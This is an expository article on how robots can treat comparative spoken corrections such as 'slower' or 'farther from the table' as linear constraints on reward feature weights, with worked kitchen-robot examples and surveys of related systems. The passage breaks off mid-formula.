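# Comparative language corrections as directional constraints on reward feature weights

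## Reward features, weights and comparative corrections

A comparative correction is a phrase, such as "slower" or "farther from the table", that a person says after watching a robot move to ask for more or less of some feature of the motion. Researchers in human-robot interaction treat these corrections as evidence about a reward function, a formula that scores every possible motion so that the robot can carry out the highest-scoring one. Reward learning is the study of how to recover that formula from what people do and say.

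Suppose a household robot is carrying plates to the sink and its owner says "slower". The robot could slow down on this trip only, or it could change its reward function so that slower motions score higher, which would make future trips slower too.

Working systems exist for the narrower response. *TempoBridge* (2026) describes a method for vision-language-action policies (neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands) in which "quickly" and "slowly" set the speed of each half of an instruction, such as picking up a mug quickly and putting it down slowly. On a real arm, the method completed 60 of 67 attempts and the same policy without it completed 60 of 66, so tempo control reduced reliability little, if at all. However, the method doesn't change the policy itself, so the user has to include "slowly" again in the next instruction.

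Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argued for the broader response in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. In one of their examples, a person pushes a robot away. The push reveals something about the person's preferences in general, and the robot should use that information beyond its current motion. A correction bears on reward weights only if one accepts some version of this argument. The word "slower" alone does not show which response the owner wants.

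### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions a robot goes through in one run. A reward feature is a measured property of a trajectory that the reward depends on, such as its speed. Φ(ξ) stands for all the features of ξ together, as a list of numbers, and the weight vector w is a second list of the same length that says how much each feature counts. The reward multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

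R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

The robot does not know the user's true weights, w*, and works with a current estimate, ŵ. This linear form of the reward has long been standard and is still in use. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a system that learns from words and physical corrections together, plans the trajectory that maximizes ŵ·Φ(ξ).

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, took the list of features as given, so learning what the user wants meant learning the weights. Treating a correction as evidence about weights assumes that this list is already adequate. If the owner said "slower" only because today's plates are the good china, a robot with no feature for fragile loads can only draw a conclusion about speed in general, which will probably be wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation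 Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses this problem with FLEX, a system that uses spoken or written corrections to edit the list by adding a missing feature, widening one that is too specific or masking one that is irrelevant.

The kitchen robot example needs only two features, speed and distance from the table, and its numbers are invented. Each feature is measured relative to its average over the robot's possible trips, in steps of 10 centimetres per second for speed and 10 centimetres for distance. A trip with features (1, −1) is therefore one step faster and one step closer to the table than average. Subtracting the averages makes the signs easy to read and doesn't change any rankings, because it shifts every trajectory's reward by the same constant. The owner's weights are w* = (−0.6, 0.8), so she dislikes speed and likes distance somewhat more strongly. A slow, wide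 trip with features (−1, 1) has a reward of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and a fast, close trip with features (1, −1) has a reward of −1.4.

Now multiply both weights by ten. The two trips earn 14 and −14, and the slow, wide one still wins. The same thing happens with any pair of trajectories and any positive number c: if w·Φ(ξ_A) is greater than w·Φ(ξ_B), then c times the first is greater than c times the second. Whichever trajectory was best in a set stays best. (A negative c would reverse every ranking, and c = 0 would erase them all.)

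Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, used the term "positive linear scaling" for multiplying a reward function by a positive constant. They treated it as one case of a general limit, that data cannot distinguish reward functions that would produce the same data. They also noted that this ambiguity is harmless when all the remaining candidates lead to the same outcome. The scale of the weights is therefore harmless for picking the best trajectory, since changing it does not change which trajectory is best.

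So only the signs and proportions of the weights affect the robot's choice, and the length of the vector can be set by convention. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) gives every weight vector length one. With two features, these vectors form a circle, which can be pictured as a clock face with the weight on speed running to the right and the weight on distance running upwards. The weights of a user who cares only about distance, and wants more of it, are at twelve o'clock. Those of a user who wants only speed are at three. The owner's weights lie on the circle because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and they are a little before eleven.

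### The parts of a comparative correction

The correction "a bit farther from the table" has a feature (distance from the table), a direction along that feature (more), a standard of comparison (the motion the speaker has just seen), and an optional degree modifier ("a bit"). "Slower" expresses both the feature and the direction in one adjective and has no degree modifier.

English speakers usually leave the standard of comparison unspoken, saying "slower" rather than "slower than you just moved". But "slower" means a different speed after a fast trip than after a slow one, and it tells a robot that has not moved yet very little. Abi Nader and colleagues account for this by modelling a speaker who watches the robot's current trajectory, compares it with their own preferences and then picks words that would move the robot's weights towards those preferences.

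A correction can also fail to name the feature. In a driving example from Abi Nader and colleagues, "Stay away!" could refer to a puddle or a traffic cone, while "Stay away from cones" is unambiguous. *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback* (Tien, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by building its first phrases from a template, "Move" followed by an adjective or its antonym. For the height of a simulated robot arm, the adjectives were "higher", "taller" and "at a greater height", and the antonyms were "lower", "shorter" and "at a lesser height". Every phrase therefore had a feature and a direction, but the template had no way to indicate how large the change should be.

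Other things people say to robots need different treatment. A command such as "stop" specifies the robot's next action. Jeon and colleagues analysed its closest mechanical counterpart, the off switch, as a choice between a trajectory in which the robot halts and stays put and one in which it carries on. Pressing the switch shows that halting has the higher reward, but the robot cannot tell from this whether it was too fast, too close or about to drop something.

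Jeon and colleagues interpreted praise such as "good" to mean that the trajectory was at least as good as the one the person expected, rather than that it had a high reward. They cited experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. The robot may never have observed the trajectory the person expected.

When a person chooses between two trajectories, the robot knows both options and learns which one the person prefers, but not why. A comparative correction gives the robot a reason for the person's dissatisfaction with one trajectory, but a learning system has to infer or construct the better one. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) did this in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* for remarks like "move farther from the stove". A physical correction, such as a push, shows the robot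 a changed motion but doesn't name the feature.

### Half-spaces and noisy choices

The choice between two trajectories is the easiest place to see what feedback does to the set of possible weights. If a person prefers ξ_A to ξ_B and makes no mistakes, then w*·Φ(ξ_A) is at least as large as w*·Φ(ξ_B), or equivalently

w*·(Φ(ξ_A) − Φ(ξ_B)) ≥ 0.

The bracket is a known list of numbers, so this is a linear inequality on the weights. It keeps only the weight vectors on one side of a plane through the origin, a region called a half-space.

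On the clock face the plane becomes a diameter. If the owner prefers the slow, wide trip to the fast, close one, the difference in features is (−1, 1) − (1, −1) = (−2, 2), an arrow that points up and to the left, towards half past ten. The diameter at right angles to this arrow runs from half past seven to half past one. Only the weight vectors on the arrow's side of that line are consistent with the choice, so the robot can discard the other half of the circle. A second choice with a different arrow adds a second diameter and leaves a narrower arc.

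The inequality applies to any feedback that ranks one trajectory above another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) writes corrections in the same form, with the corrected trajectory as ξ_A and the robot's own as ξ_B. It also proves that comparisons narrow the weights further than corrections do, because a correction can only compare two trajectories with the same starting state. This proof covers the full set of constraints that each type of feedback allows, and does not show whether a single comparison narrows the weights further than a single correction.

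People do make mistakes, and a hard cut would then throw away the true weights for good. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference in reward into a probability:

P(person picks ξ_A over ξ_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(ξ_A) − R(ξ_B)))).

The person picks ξ_A with probability one half if the two rewards are equal, about 0.73 if ξ_A's reward is higher by 1, and about 0.95 if it is higher by 3. Under this model, a choice makes the weights on the wrong side of the diameter less likely but does not eliminate any of them.

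The scale of the weights does not affect which trajectory is best, but it does affect this probability. Doubling every weight turns a reward difference of 1 into 2, which raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88. The person has the same ranking as before but follows it more reliably. Many researchers therefore restrict the length of the weight vector and represent reliability with a separate number, the rationality coefficient β, which multiplies the reward difference inside the exponential.

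### Why a choice between two trajectories tells the robot so little

A bit is the information gained by halving a set of equally likely possibilities. Bıyık and colleagues wrote in their 2020 paper that a comparison between two trajectories provides at most one bit, a figure now commonly used to argue for richer feedback. Mirenzi and Admoni point out that this limit holds in expectation, for a robot that picks its own questions without knowing the answers. A teacher who knows the true weights can pick a pair of trajectories that rules out more than half of the remaining candidate weights. In Mirenzi and Admoni's two-dimensional example, one such pair rules out three quarters of the candidates, which amounts to two bits.

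The owner who says "slower" is somewhat like the teacher, because she decides what to bring up. Even if the kitchen robot understands only "faster", "slower", "closer" and "farther", her choice among these four phrases can convey up to two bits of information, though less if the robot could have guessed the phrase.

The robot's own questions can also be hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with possible speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would split this range most evenly, but no one can see the difference. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts nearly random choices when the options differ little. If two trips past the kitchen table differ only by a tenth of a step in speed, the owner's rewards for them differ by 0.06, and she picks the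 better trip with a probability of 0.515.

A choice between two trajectories also doesn't show which feature decided it. Tien and colleagues gave the example of a user who wants a robot to move quickly and to keep away from fragile objects, but who has to choose between a trajectory that is fast but near them and one that is slow but far. The same problem arises in the kitchen example if a second user, who likes speed, has weights (0.6, 0.8). She scores the slow, wide trip at 0.2 and the fast, close one at −0.2, so she picks the slow, wide trip, just as the owner does. From an error-free choice, the robot cannot tell whether its user likes or dislikes speed. With noisy choices it could eventually tell the two users apart, since the owner picks that trip about 94 per cent of the time and the second user about 60 per cent, but this takes many repetitions. If the second user adds "faster", she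 tells the robot that she likes speed.

Some older evidence suggests that naming the feature helps. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people which of two driving trajectories they preferred and which feature was most responsible. With simulated users who made no errors, the extra answer raised the probability assigned to the true weights and improved driving under the learned reward. In a pilot with a few real people, the choices between trajectories also became more reliable. The estimated β rose from 1.6 to 5.65, which for a reward difference of 1 would mean picking the better trajectory more than 99 per cent of the time instead of 83 per cent. Part of that gain may have come from the selection of trajectories, because the algorithm favoured pairs that differed in only a few features.

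## How a comparative phrase becomes a direction in feature space

To use "slower" as evidence about its weights, a robot must first turn the word into numbers, usually a direction vector, d, with one entry per reward feature. An entry is positive if the speaker wants more of the feature, negative if they want less, and zero if the phrase doesn't mention it. With the kitchen robot's two features, speed and distance from the table, "slower" becomes (−1, 0) and "farther" becomes (0, 1). The zero in "slower" means only that this remark gives no information about the owner's preference for distance, which the owner may still care about.

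Encoding "slower and farther" as two vectors, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), preserves information that the single vector (−1, 1) loses. The user with weights (0.6, 0.8) likes speed, so she would never say "slower". She would still gain from a step along (−1, 1), because the extra distance is worth more to her than the lost speed. The single vector therefore doesn't rule out her weights, but (−1, 0) does.

### Hand-made lists

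A designer can write the list of directions by hand. *ExTraCT* (Yow, Garg and colleagues, 2024) does this for a robot arm. Its list has two entries for each object in view (more distance from it and less) and six for moving up, down, left, right, forwards and backwards. Each entry has a few phrases, such as "Stay away from" followed by the object's name. The system reshapes the arm's current path and has no reward weights, but a reward learner would also need to map words to a signed feature.

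When a user says something that is not on the list, the system picks the entry with the most similar phrase. It measures similarity with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to sentences so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. This works poorly for opposites, which can score higher than paraphrases. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, "Stay closer to the Egyptian cat" scored 0.91 for similarity to "Stay further away from the Egyptian cat", while "Walk a bit further away from the Egyptian cat" scored 0.89.

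Errors of this kind reversed some corrections. For example, the system matched "Stay further away from the pineapple" to "Stay close to pineapple" and moved the arm closer. In a simulation study with 15 participants, who chose some corrections themselves and received the rest from the researchers, 27 of 225 corrections failed. Five failures came from a wrong match, ten from remarks that named more than one change, and twelve from requests that the list did not cover, such as "Move below the fridge". Adding the mismatched phrases to the list removed the wrong matches, but Yow and colleagues checked this on the same remarks that had exposed the problem. *OVITA* (2025), which describes a system for adapting trajectories to open-ended instructions, argues that ExTraCT's dependence on handcrafted features limits how far it generalises.

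### More of what?

Even when a phrase is matched to the right feature, the direction is wrong if the designer has mixed up the feature's sign. "Farther from the table" is +1 on a feature that measures distance and −1 on one that measures proximity. Either feature works if the robot uses it consistently. Suppose the designer in the invented kitchen example replaces distance with proximity, defined as negative distance. The owner's weights change from (−0.6, 0.8) to (−0.6, −0.8), "farther" changes from (0, 1) to (0, −1), and w*·d remains 0.8.

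Suppose the designer changes the feature but forgets to update the phrase list. "Farther" still maps to (0, 1), w*·d is −0.8, and the robot interprets the remark as a request for more proximity. It moves closer to the table on the next trip. When the owner says "farther" again, the robot moves even closer.

It is easy to reverse the direction of a comparative phrase by mistake. In a table of phrases for a feeding robot, the preprint by Yow and colleagues lists "Move faster" under a decrease in speed and "I want a bigger bite" under a decrease in bite size. The robot did speed up after "Feed faster", so the error is probably only in the printed table.

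A feature's name can also suggest the wrong direction. QuickLAP, the system by Abi Nader and colleagues, has a feature called "off_road", which its prompts describe as a penalty for driving off the road. But the feature's value is highest, at 1, when the car is within bounds, and it falls as the car strays. A higher value is therefore better, and the simulated driver's true weight on the feature is positive. Anyone relying on the name alone would give "stay on the road" a negative sign.

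### Learning directions from pairs of trajectories

Yang and colleagues trained a system to place trajectories and phrases in one shared space, without assigning signs to phrases by hand at the learning stage. In that space, each phrase is a vector that should point from trajectories with less of some quality to trajectories with more of it.

Each training example has two trajectories, A and B, and a phrase that describes how B differs from A. If the robot moves faster in B, the phrase can be "move faster", even if every user would prefer A. The robot learns what "faster" means from these examples before it learns whether anyone wants it. Since the phrases don't depend on users' preferences, the same data can be used for users with opposite preferences.

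A neural network turns the trajectories into vectors φ_A and φ_B, and a language model turns the phrase into a vector ψ. Training then reduces the alignment loss

L = −log sigmoid(ψ·(φ_B − φ_A)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If ψ is at right angles to the difference between the trajectories, the dot product is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If ψ points the right way and the dot product is 2, the loss falls to 0.13. If it points the wrong way and the dot product is −2, the loss rises to 2.13. The formula has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry model, but the phrase takes the place of the user's weights.

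Making the vectors longer can lower this loss without improving their direction. For example, doubling ψ when the dot product is 1 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. Yang and colleagues therefore added two penalties on the vectors' norms, or lengths. One applies to trajectory vectors longer than 1, and the other pulls the length of every phrase vector towards 1. If both constraints held exactly, two trajectory vectors could be at most 2 apart, so the dot product could not exceed 2 and the loss could not fall below 0.13. The second penalty also pushes "a bit higher" and "much higher" towards the same length, which removes one possible way to encode the difference in degree between them.

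Yang and colleagues used T5, a language model already trained on a large body of text. Training a new one would have required far more examples than they had. They first kept T5's parameters fixed while they trained the trajectory network to fit it, then fine-tuned the two together.

The method still needed a hand-made list of features to produce its training data. For a simulated arm lifting a cube, Yang and colleagues chose five: height, speed, distance to a bottle, distance to the cube and success at lifting. For a second simulated arm, which pressed a button, they chose three. They wrote phrases for an increase and a decrease in each feature and used GPT-3.5 to expand them into 629 sentences for the first arm and 660 for the second. The trajectories came from robots they trained with randomly chosen reward weights, which gave a range of behaviour to compare. Once the data exist, the networks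 don't need the feature list, but they can't be expected to work on remarks about objects the data never included.

An answer counted as correct if ψ·(φ_B − φ_A) was positive, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On held-out trajectories and sentences, the system with fine-tuned T5 reached 84.9 per cent accuracy for the cube task and 82.9 per cent for the button task, which means the phrase pointed the wrong way for roughly one pair in six. With T5 frozen throughout, accuracy was 76.3 and 73.4 per cent.

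The similarity scores for the Egyptian cat suggest one reason why freezing T5 hurt performance. Vectors with a similarity of 0.91 are only about 25 degrees apart, whereas "closer" and "further away" should be 180 degrees apart. If a system used two such vectors as directions without further training, a randomly oriented difference between trajectories would get the same sign from both about 86 per cent of the time. A trained trajectory network can exploit the small gap between the vectors, but fine-tuning T5 can widen it. This is at best a partial explanation, because Yow and colleagues measured the similarities in a different language model.

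The accuracy figure is also a fairly weak test of a direction, because it measures only how often the sign is right. If higher trajectories in the training data also tend to be slower, the system might learn a direction for "higher" with +1 on height and −0.5 on speed (invented numbers). This direction gives the right answer for any pair in which B is higher and equally fast, and for many other pairs too. But a robot that used it to update reward weights would treat every "higher" as a request for less speed as well.

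Yang and colleagues then learned reward functions in this space. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same space and adds a method for choosing which trajectories to show the user.

### Asking a language model about the situation

A general-purpose language model can work out a direction without paired trajectories. Abi Nader and colleagues gave GPT-4o the user's remark, a name and short description of every feature, how much the user's steering had just changed each one, and the current weights. The model returned the features the remark was about and a proposed change to their weights.

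The situation matters most for vague remarks. No sensible phrase list would include "Careful!", but if the driver has just steered away from a traffic cone, the remark is probably about the cone. When Abi Nader and colleagues removed the feature changes and weights from the prompt, the model could no longer link such remarks to the right features, and the learned weights were less accurate. The simulated drivers in this test made six remarks that all had the same purpose, avoiding the cone, so the experiment is better evidence about how the model handles vague remarks than about whether it gives a feature the right sign.

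The prompt leaves the sign somewhat unclear. It specifies the size of each weight change as a number between 0 and 6, but later calls for a change "with direction". A model that kept to the stated range could never lower a weight. This would have mattered little in these experiments, where more of every feature was desirable, but it could matter a great deal if the correction were "slower" and the feature were simply speed.

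### Does one phrase have one direction?

Research on colour words gives a reason to doubt a fixed list's assumption that "slower" is the same vector every time. In *'Lighter' Can Still Be Dark*, Winn and Muresan (2018) trained a small neural network to turn a starting colour and a comparative such as "lighter" or "darker" into a vector in RGB space, where three numbers give the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. When they trained it on "darker" with teal examples and then with pink ones, it produced different vectors for the same teal sample.

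Winn and Muresan took their data from an online survey in which people named colours. If the survey had samples of "blue" and "light blue", they treated the step from the first to the second as an example of "lighter". This gave them 415 combinations of a starting colour, a comparative and a target colour. They scored each arrow by its cosine similarity to the correct one, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. The average was 0.65, an error of about 50 degrees. An arrow that far off would still pass the sign test that Yang and colleagues used.

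The network could handle a new pairing of a familiar word with a familiar colour, with an average of 0.68. The average fell to 0.40 when the starting colour was unfamiliar and to 0.41 when the word was unfamiliar. When both were unfamiliar, it was −0.21, so the arrows tended to point away from the target, but this average comes from only 11 combinations.

Some of the variation in direction comes from how Winn and Muresan built the data. They used the average "light blue" as the target for every sample of "blue", so all the arrows for that pair end at the same point. Arrows that start in different places must therefore point in different directions, even if "lighter" means the same thing to everyone.

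When the features are RGB values, the direction for "darker" depends on the starting colour. Suppose "darker" means moving straight towards black (0, 0, 0). The web colour teal (0, 128, 128) then loses equal amounts of green and blue and no red, while pink (255, 192, 203) loses more red than green or blue. These two directions are about 42 degrees apart. If one of the features were lightness, "darker" would be −1 on that feature for both colours.

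A comparative phrase can have a stable direction, but only if the designer picks features that match what people talk about. If the kitchen robot's features were its coordinates in the room, "farther from the table" would mean moving left on one side of the table and right on the other. With a feature for distance from the table, the phrase maps to +1 on both sides. Yow and colleagues grouped "Move further away from table" with "Move higher", which makes sense for an arm working above a tabletop but not for a robot driving past the table.

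For some reasonable features, a comparative phrase has no fixed sign. The speed feature in QuickLAP is 1 − ((v − v_target)/v_target)², where v is the car's speed and v_target is the speed limit. It is highest at the limit and falls off on both sides, so "slower" means a higher feature value when the car is above the limit and a lower one when it is below. A system therefore has to check the current speed before assigning a sign.

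### Directions with no weight to move

A robot can also follow a direction without learning anything about the user's reward. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues subtracted the current trajectory's vector from that of each alternative in a fixed set, then chose the alternative whose difference best matched the phrase. Over 15 rounds of simulated feedback, the trajectories improved but did not reach the best available reward. The robot ignored earlier rounds, so it could get stuck alternating between trajectories that were good but not the best.

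Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, converted corrections into terms added to a planner's cost. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and the planner picks the motion with the lowest total cost. Their neural network takes an image of the scene, the robot's state and a sentence, and produces a map that assigns a cost to every position and a mask that marks where the map applies. For "stay away from" an object, the training map was minus the distance to the object, so the cost falls as the robot moves away. The sign trap also arises here, because "farther" is −1 on distance in a cost and +1 in a reward.

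A correction that subtracts k times the distance from the cost has the same effect on the planner as raising the reward weight on distance by k. However, k comes from how the designers scaled their maps, and the system doesn't estimate how much the user cares about distance. Constraints such as "slower" and "stay away" remain in the cost once the user adds them, while an intermediate destination is removed when the robot reaches it.

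The planner that Sharma and colleagues started with got stuck on 6.4 per cent of its simulated problems. One spoken-style correction, supplied as text, solved 81 per cent of these, and a second raised the figure to 93 per cent. These figures measure whether the robot reached its goal, not whether it moved as the user liked. In a separate test in which the robot had only the sentence to guide it, instructions about speed always succeeded and "stay away" succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Instructions to go to the left of an object succeeded 45 per cent of the time, and instructions to go behind it succeeded 20 per cent of the time. Phrases that ask for more or less of one quantity seem to have been easier for the robot to follow.

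Vision-language-action policies usually have neither an explicit cost function nor reward weights for a user to adjust. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested how much a single sentence could correct two such policies while the policies stayed frozen. A language model, GPT-5 mini, converts each clause into a dimension of movement, a sign, a term for the size and a time window. For example, "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" becomes the vertical axis, −1, "more" and 1 to 2 seconds. The system then adds a small push in that direction to the policy's own commands during that window. The direction here is in action space, so "down" has the same sign wherever the robot is.

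Kwon and colleagues first sorted the policies' failures on 90 simulated tasks. In 22 or 23 per cent of the failing instructions, depending on the policy, the robot reached the right target but moved too far, not far enough, or with the wrong force. They argue that a comparative correction can address only this group. In the rest, the robot misunderstood the instruction, picked the wrong object or abandoned a plan halfway, and a shift along an axis cannot express a correction such as "the other bowl".

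They then wrote corrections for one of the two policies. These recovered 65 of 139 failed attempts on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, it completed 10 of 30 pick-and-place attempts in each of two conditions with a familiar object. One correction for each failing run of ten raised both scores to 30 out of 30, and the score with a new object rose from 2 to 24. Scores for folding a shirt and stacking boxes, which need several steps, stayed at 0 out of 30.

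The simulated gains are harder to interpret because the researchers didn't compare them with letting the policy try again without a correction, and some of the failed attempts might have succeeded on a second try. The researchers also wrote the corrections themselves, so the results may not carry over to ordinary users. When they asked GPT-5 mini to write corrections from videos of the failures, its corrections recovered none of them in up to ten attempts. They suggest that people contribute a sense of size and timing that the model lacked, though they tried only one model with a simple prompt.

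The sentence does not change the policy. The system stores the push and replays it on later attempts at the same task, and a new task or camera position requires a new sentence. Replaying the push can also cause failures, because the system applies the same push whether or not the policy was about to fail. On a task that involved putting a mug in a microwave, Kwon and colleagues applied one correction to all 50 attempts. It fixed 5 of the 9 attempts that had failed, but caused 8 of the 41 that had succeeded to fail.

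## Which weights a correction rules out

Once a robot has turned "faster" into the direction vector (1, 0), it still has to work out what the vector implies about the user's weights. Under the sign reading, the user's reward rises in direction d:

w*·d > 0.

Under the shift reading, the true weights lie further along d than the robot's current estimate does:

(w* − ŵ)·d > 0.

Under the sign reading, "faster" means that the user likes speed, whereas under the shift reading it means only that the user likes speed more, or dislikes it less, than the robot assumed.

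These two inequalities can disagree. In an invented example, the features of the kitchen robot's possible trips fill a disc of radius one, centred on the average trip at (0, 0). For a weight vector of length one, the highest-scoring trip lies on the rim in the vector's direction, so its features equal the weights. The robot's estimate is ŵ = (−0.8, 0.6), so it makes the trip with features (−0.8, 0.6). A guest's weights are w* = (−0.3, 0.95), which have length one after rounding, so her favourite trip has features (−0.3, 0.95). That trip is faster than the one she has just watched and passes farther from the table, and she says "faster".

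The guest dislikes speed, so w*·d is −0.3, and the sign reading would rule out her true weights. The shift reading gives −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5, which is positive, so it correctly keeps them. The robot's weight on speed had the right sign, but the robot was giving up too much distance from the table to go slowly.

Multiplying the guest's weights by ten gives (−3, 9.5). Her favourite trip stays the same and she still says "faster", but (w* − ŵ)·d is now −3 + 0.8 = −2.2, so the shift reading fails too. The shift reading works only if w* and ŵ are on the same scale, for example if both have length one. The sign reading needs no fixed scale, because multiplying w* by a positive number never changes the sign of w*·d.

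A disc is also the ideal shape for the shift reading, because the user's favourite trip minus the robot's trip equals w* − ŵ. The reading can fail if there is a third feature, smoothness, that the robot can hardly vary. Suppose the possible trips fill a ball flattened to a tenth of its thickness in that dimension, the robot's estimate is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the user's weights are (0.5, 0, 0.87). Her favourite trip has a speed of 0.99 and the robot's has a speed of 0.6, because speed is the only feature she values that the robot can vary much. She therefore says "faster", and the shift reading wrongly implies that her weight on speed is higher than the robot's estimate, even though both weight vectors have length one.

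The sign reading is valid when only one feature changes. If the user would prefer the same trip with k more of the feature, where k is positive, then w*·(Φ(ξ) + kd) > w*·Φ(ξ). Subtracting w*·Φ(ξ) from both sides and dividing by k gives w*·d > 0. The guest on the disc would not ask for such a change, because going 0.1 faster at the same distance from the table would lower her reward from 0.81 to 0.78. She wants a trip that is both faster and farther from the table, but she mentions only one of these changes. A robot could avoid this confusion by asking whether she would like the same trip at a higher speed.

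The two readings also differ on when a user will stop correcting the robot. Under the shift reading, a user whose weights match the robot's estimate has nothing left to correct. Under the sign reading, a user who likes speed could truthfully say "faster" after every trip, even the best one.

### Signs without ratios

On the clock face of weight vectors, the sign reading of "slower" keeps the left half, the 180 degrees from six o'clock through nine to twelve. "Farther from the table" keeps the upper half, so the two phrases together leave the 90 degrees between nine and twelve, which include the owner's weights, (−0.6, 0.8). If she repeats either phrase, the robot learns nothing new, because the repeat rules out the same half as before.

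One-feature phrases can reveal only the signs of the weights. The direction vector of such a phrase has a single non-zero entry, so w*·d is one weight multiplied by that entry, and for a given phrase, whether the product is positive depends only on the weight's sign. Two weight vectors with the same signs therefore satisfy the same inequalities. If one of them is the true vector and every correction is accurate, no one-feature correction can rule out the other. With n features, n phrases are enough to determine every sign (if no weight is zero), which leaves 1/2ⁿ of the possible directions. For ten features that is less than a thousandth, but the corrections still don't determine whether speed matters a hundred times as much as distance or a hundredth as much.

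Suppose the robot has to choose between a fast trip far from the table, with features (0.7, 0.7), and a slow trip close to it, with features (−0.7, −0.7). The owner's weights give these trips rewards of 0.14 and −0.14. A robot with the estimate (−0.8, 0.6) has the right signs but scores the trips at −0.14 and 0.14, so it chooses the slow trip, which she likes less.

Under the sign reading, the owner has to describe a trade-off to reveal a ratio. If she says "farther, even if you have to go just as much faster", the robot can encode the remark as the single vector (1, 1). Together with the earlier cuts, this leaves the 45 degrees between half past ten and twelve, where distance matters more than speed. The owner's choice of which feature to mention is also evidence about ratios, but to use it, the robot needs a model of how people choose their remarks.

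Recommender systems, which suggest products such as films or flights, have long handled remarks like "cheaper", which researchers call critiques. According to *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (2021), designers usually treat a critique as a constraint on items, so that a system won't respond to "too expensive" with a more expensive plane ticket. This shortens the list of tickets but doesn't measure how much the traveller cares about price compared with, say, flight time. Latent linear critiquing, which Luo, Sanner and colleagues introduced in 2020, is closer to the robot's problem. As *Self-Supervised Bot Play for Conversational Recommendation with Justifications* (2021) describes it, the method learns a linear map from how often a user has mentioned each aspect of a product to a vector representing the user's tastes. At each turn of the conversation, it solves a linear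 programme (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) to set the weight of each critique. In the paper's comparison, this took about ten times as long as the neural-network methods.

### Cutting through the current estimate

Under the shift reading, the robot can learn ratios from one-feature phrases, because the position of each cut depends on its estimate at the time. Suppose the robot already knows that the guest likes distance, so only the upper half of the clock face remains. When she says "faster" after the first trip, she rules out speed weights below −0.8, which leaves 143 degrees. The robot takes the middle of this arc, (0.32, 0.95), as its next estimate. The next trip is too fast for her, so she says "slower", which leaves 72 degrees. The middle of this arc is (−0.30, 0.95), which matches her weights to two decimal places. Getting this close after two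 remarks is luck, but each later cut would halve the arc again. Under the sign reading, "faster" and "slower" contradict each other and leave no weight vector. However, a user who likes a medium speed could also say the same two words.

In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) built an algorithm in which each correction cuts the set of possible weights through the current estimate, and analysed how quickly the remaining set shrinks. A person watches the robot carry out its plan and presses a key that nudges the robot's inputs, such as motor torques, in one direction. The algorithm ignores the size of the nudge and assumes only that a small enough step in that direction would make the motion better for that person.

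Earlier methods assumed that the whole corrected motion was better than the original. This assumption fails if the person pushes too far, and fewer corrections satisfy it as the robot approaches the desired motion. But half of all possible directions satisfy Jin and colleagues' assumption, however close the robot already is.

Jin and colleagues wrote their derivation in terms of costs. In terms of rewards, the robot first uses a model of its own dynamics to calculate how a small nudge at that moment would change the rest of the trajectory, and from this how fast each feature would change. These rates make up the vector d. The reward also has a fixed term, such as a penalty for ending far from the goal, whose weight the robot does not learn. Call the rate at which this term changes c. Since the nudge improves the motion for the user,

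w*·d + c > 0.

The robot can calculate both d and c, so this is a linear inequality on the unknown weights. The robot chose its plan because it was the best it could find under ŵ, which means that a small nudge brings no first-order gain or loss by its own estimate, and ŵ·d + c = 0. Subtracting this equation from the inequality gives

(w* − ŵ)·d > 0.

This is the shift reading, and the plane that separates the remaining weights from those the correction rules out passes through ŵ. The fixed goal term also sets the scale of the learned weights. If they all grew tenfold, reaching the goal would count for relatively less in the reward, and the robot would move differently.

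Without a fixed term, c is 0 and so is ŵ·d. The inequalities w*·d > 0 and (w* − ŵ)·d > 0 are then the same, so the sign reading and the shift reading agree. In the disc example, a robot at (−0.8, 0.6) that speeds up by moving along the rim also moves away from the table, so its features change in the direction (0.6, 0.8). For the guest, w*·d is −0.18 + 0.76 = 0.58, which stays positive if her weights grow tenfold. The original disagreement arose because the robot interpreted "faster" as a change in speed alone, but the change she wanted involved both features.

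### How fast the remaining set shrinks

The algorithm starts with a box that sets a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Every correction cuts off part of what remains. The cut always passes through the current estimate, so if the estimate is near the edge, the cut may remove only a sliver. Jin and colleagues therefore put each new estimate at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set.

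They relied on an older theorem according to which each cut then leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the volume, where r is the number of weights. If R is the largest absolute value that the box allows for any weight and ε is the accuracy the designer wants, the algorithm needs at most

K = r·log(R/ε) / (−log(1 − 1/r))

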